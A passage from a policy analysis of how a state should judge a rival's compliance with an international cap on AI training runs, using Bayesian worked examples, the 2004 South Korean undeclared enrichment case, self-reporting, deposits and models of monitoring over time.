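Suppose B signs, and a company in A then breaks the cap. B has to decide whether A's government was behind it. *Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter 2002) uses a game-theoretic model to study a similar problem in peace talks. Extremists on one side use violence to wreck a deal between the moderates on both sides. The targeted side does not know whether the other side's moderates cannot control their extremists or will not. Violence is most likely to make the talks fail when the targeted side thinks those moderates were strong enough to prevent it. An attack is weaker evidence of the moderates' intentions when they look weak.

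Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), apply this to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. His election victory in 1996 showed Israelis that he was popular and powerful. When Hamas attacks continued, many concluded that he could have cracked down and had chosen not to.

The same reasoning works for a training cap. Imagine 1,000 governments in A's position, of which B believes 900 are honest and 100 are cheating. If 80% of the cheating governments have a violation, that makes 80 violations. Suppose honest governments have strong control over their companies, and only 5% of them have a violation. That adds 45 violations, so 45 of the 125 governments with a violation are honest, and B's belief in A's good faith should fall from 90% to 36%. If honest governments instead have weak control, and 40% of them have a violation, then 360 of the 440 governments with a violation are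 honest, and B's belief should fall only to 82%.

| A's control over its companies | Chance of a violation at the start | Belief in good faith after one violation | Chance of another in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 12.5% | 36% | 53% |
| Weak | 44% | 82% | 47% |

After one violation, B thinks much better of the weak government than of the strong one, but it should expect another violation from either about half the time. Weak control makes an honest explanation for the past violation likely, but it could also lead to more violations if it persists. B might therefore forgive the weak government and still be wise to leave the agreement, unless A's control improves.

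The comparison with extremists is imperfect because extremists want everyone to notice their attacks, while a company that breaks the cap will try to hide it, and a cheating government will help. If a cheating government hid its violations so well that B saw one only 20% of the time, a violation in a country with strong control would lower B's belief to 69% instead of 36%. A clean year would raise B's belief from 90% to only about 91%, compared with 98% if cheating were easy to see.

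### The advantage of looking weak

On these numbers, A has a reason to seem weaker than it is. Suppose B will leave the agreement once its belief in A's good faith drops below 50%. One violation is enough to make B leave if it thinks A has strong control. If B thinks A's control is weak, its belief falls to 82% after the first violation, 69% after the second, 53% after the third and 36% after the fourth. A cheating government that seemed weak could therefore break the cap three times without B leaving.

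A government that wanted to seem less able to control its AI companies than it is would not need to lie much. It could keep its inspectorate small, let a few minor offenders escape, and complain about its courts or provinces. An honest government faces a milder temptation to leave its control weak, since every improvement makes the next violation look worse.

A would like its control to look weak after the first violation but strong during the negotiations. A country with weak control starts with a 44% chance of a violation, which gives B less reason to sign. Putnam noted that negotiators who have shown that they can deliver at home are more credible, which makes it easier for them to strike deals.

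B can take advantage of this by settling early whether A can control its companies. The two sides could have an outside body certify A's oversight before the agreement starts, and record the result. If A later said it could not control its companies, it would have to explain what had changed. A government that admitted to weak control at the outset could still join, but with more inspectors or a lower cap.

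B should also decide in advance how it will respond when the evidence is unclear. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who cannot be sure who attacked. It finds that committing to a response beforehand improves deterrence, but that insisting on too much certainty about the attacker can weaken it, and that committing to retaliate more after every signal is not always wise. B's doubt is about whether officials were involved. If B did nothing until it had proof, A could cheat safely through a private company. B would avoid both mistakes by committing to a modest, automatic response to any violation and a much larger one if evidence of official involvement emerged.

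### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) records that the experiments produced only 200 milligrams, enriched to about 10% on average and up to 77%. The institute had also separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982. South Korea's excuse was that the government had neither known about nor authorised any of this work, and that only the institute's president had approved the laser experiments.

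South Korea's earlier conduct weakened its case. IAEA inspectors had found traces of plutonium in 1997 and raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment until March 2004. It had also refused two requests to visit the laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past*, a diplomatic source thought higher officials had probably known, because the work involved 14 government scientists, expensive equipment and past efforts to deceive the agency.

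The situation changed in February 2004, when a new agreement took effect that required South Korea to declare more and gave inspectors wider access. The government says it discovered the laser experiments that June, and it reported them two months later. Inspectors arrived within a week, interviewed scientists, took samples and sealed the dismantled equipment. They also found some uranium processing that the August declaration had left out.

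The agency's board expressed "serious concern" in November but welcomed South Korea's cooperation and did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. That seems reasonable, since the quantities were far too small for a bomb and the agency found no sign that the work had continued. But the inspectors never had to accept the government's word about who knew, because they could check whether the experiments had stopped, which mattered more for the future. B should give more credit for the uranium disclosure than for the plutonium one, since South Korea admitted to the plutonium only after inspectors had found it.

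### Ways to make a pledge worth more

Prompt self-reporting is the easiest way for A to show that it is not cheating. Suppose A has strong control, and honest governments report 80% of their companies' violations before anyone else finds them, while cheating governments report 5%. B's belief in A's good faith would stay at 90% after a self-reported violation, but fall to 11% after one that B had to discover itself. This difference depends on cheating governments having something to lose by confessing. A clever one might report a trivial violation to seem honest while hiding a serious one, so B should check what each report omits.

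Punishing the offender helps if B can see the punishment and if it takes away what the violation gained. Kydd and Walter note that the targeted side often cannot see how hard moderates are cracking down, so it judges them mainly by whether attacks continue. A fine is also hard to verify, because a government could quietly refund it. Shutting down the company's chips for a year under B's inspection is much easier to observe. It would also hurt a government that had ordered the run more than one that had not, since the government that ordered it would lose chips it was counting on.

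Direct access to companies lets inspectors learn things that A's officials don't know or won't say. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism for checking compliance inside a country, on the assumption that states will not trust each other to enforce an agreement on themselves. Many proposals concentrate on machines. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, but only five protect whistleblowers and four provide for interviews or other human intelligence. Chip records can show that a run broke the cap, but B will probably need to talk to the engineers to find out whether a minister knew about it.

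A could also put down a deposit that it would lose if the cap were broken. Patell and Guest discuss this as a way for the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and they call it speculative. In their most practical version, a country would keep many chips in a place it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Nobody would have to decide when to return the deposit, because the owner could use the chips throughout.

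The deposit would have to be very large. Suppose a secret run is worth $10 billion to A, which would keep the model even if caught, and B has a 50% chance of catching it. The deposit must then exceed $20 billion, or about 640,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices. Patell and Guest add that a sum that looks huge now might seem trivial to a country made rich by powerful AI, which might also take its property back by force. The host would also have to make sure nobody used the deposited chips for the forbidden run.

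Unlike the other measures, a deposit makes weak control expensive. If A lost the $20 billion after any violation, an honest government with strong control would expect to lose $1 billion per period and one with weak control $8 billion. A could not recover the money by pleading weakness, and a weak government would save money by hiring inspectors. The risk is that honest but weak governments would refuse to sign. They might accept if a private violation that they reported promptly cost them only a tenth of the deposit.

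Someone also has to decide when A has lost its deposit, and A's allies may try to block the decision. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed this by requiring a vote to stop the penalty rather than to impose it. Once a participant notified the Security Council of a significant failure to comply, UN sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest see a difficulty in copying this, because a very powerful state may find a way to win such a vote, but without the option of a vote, a false alarm could be disastrous.

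The last option is for A to promise less. In the first estimate, a pledge covering A's six largest developers has a 75% chance of holding, against 36% for one covering thirty companies. B gets less protection but can rely on it more. Some promises are also much easier to check than others. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared goal, whereas rules on what data centres compute would need about five years of serious preparation before they could be verified. A could begin with a pooling agreement and add rules on data centres later.

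A promise can also cover a shorter period. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments' views of AI's risks and benefits change quickly, and that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, which includes having a plausible way out. A two-year cap with a right to leave on notice might therefore be more credible than a permanent one, and B would at least know when A had stopped complying.

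### Secrets and deadlines

Most of these measures face the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative*, an analysis in War on the Rocks, why asking for more access can make the trade-off worse. If state A fears that inspectors will learn how quickly it can mobilise its chips, it restricts what they see. State B is then less certain that A is complying, and its politicians demand more access, which makes A more afraid. Better AI analysis does not necessarily help, because a tool that finds hidden runs can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records.

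Technical evidence alone can't settle how much a rival should discount a pledge. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. A rival faces the same kind of choice when it decides how much confidence in a pledge it needs to sign an agreement or stay in one.

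Daley would have inspectors collect only what they need to judge compliance, and let the inspected country check what they took and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. The pledge in his example is also narrower than a cap. Each country would declare its large training runs in advance and allow monitoring, which would give B warning of A's runs without limiting their size. A's companies would have much less reason to cheat, so *p* should be lower, though a company that wanted to surprise its competitors might still hide a run.

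Daley also insists that violations be detected quickly. If B discovers a forbidden run only after the company has trained and copied the model, B has learned something about A but can no longer prevent the harm. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps. The parties would agree beforehand on which violations are significant and what the consequences would be.

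*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly a secret programme must be detected during a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up faster the longer the pause lasts. In the paper's example, a secret programme begun at the start of the pause would take the follower 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, but one begun two years later would take only 5.7 months. Monitoring has to become more intensive to compensate, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

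These dates depend on assumed values and are not forecasts. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the secrets it exposes, which are Daley's main concern. Including them would probably shorten the agreement's life. The direction of the result still matters for B, because the time available shrinks as the pause goes on. An inquiry as long as the four months Washington and Beijing spent on the ring magnets would take a third of that time at the start of Gan's pause, but about 70% of it two years later. B should therefore recalculate its discount at fixed dates, perhaps every six months, and ask for faster access to A's companies each time the pause is renewed.
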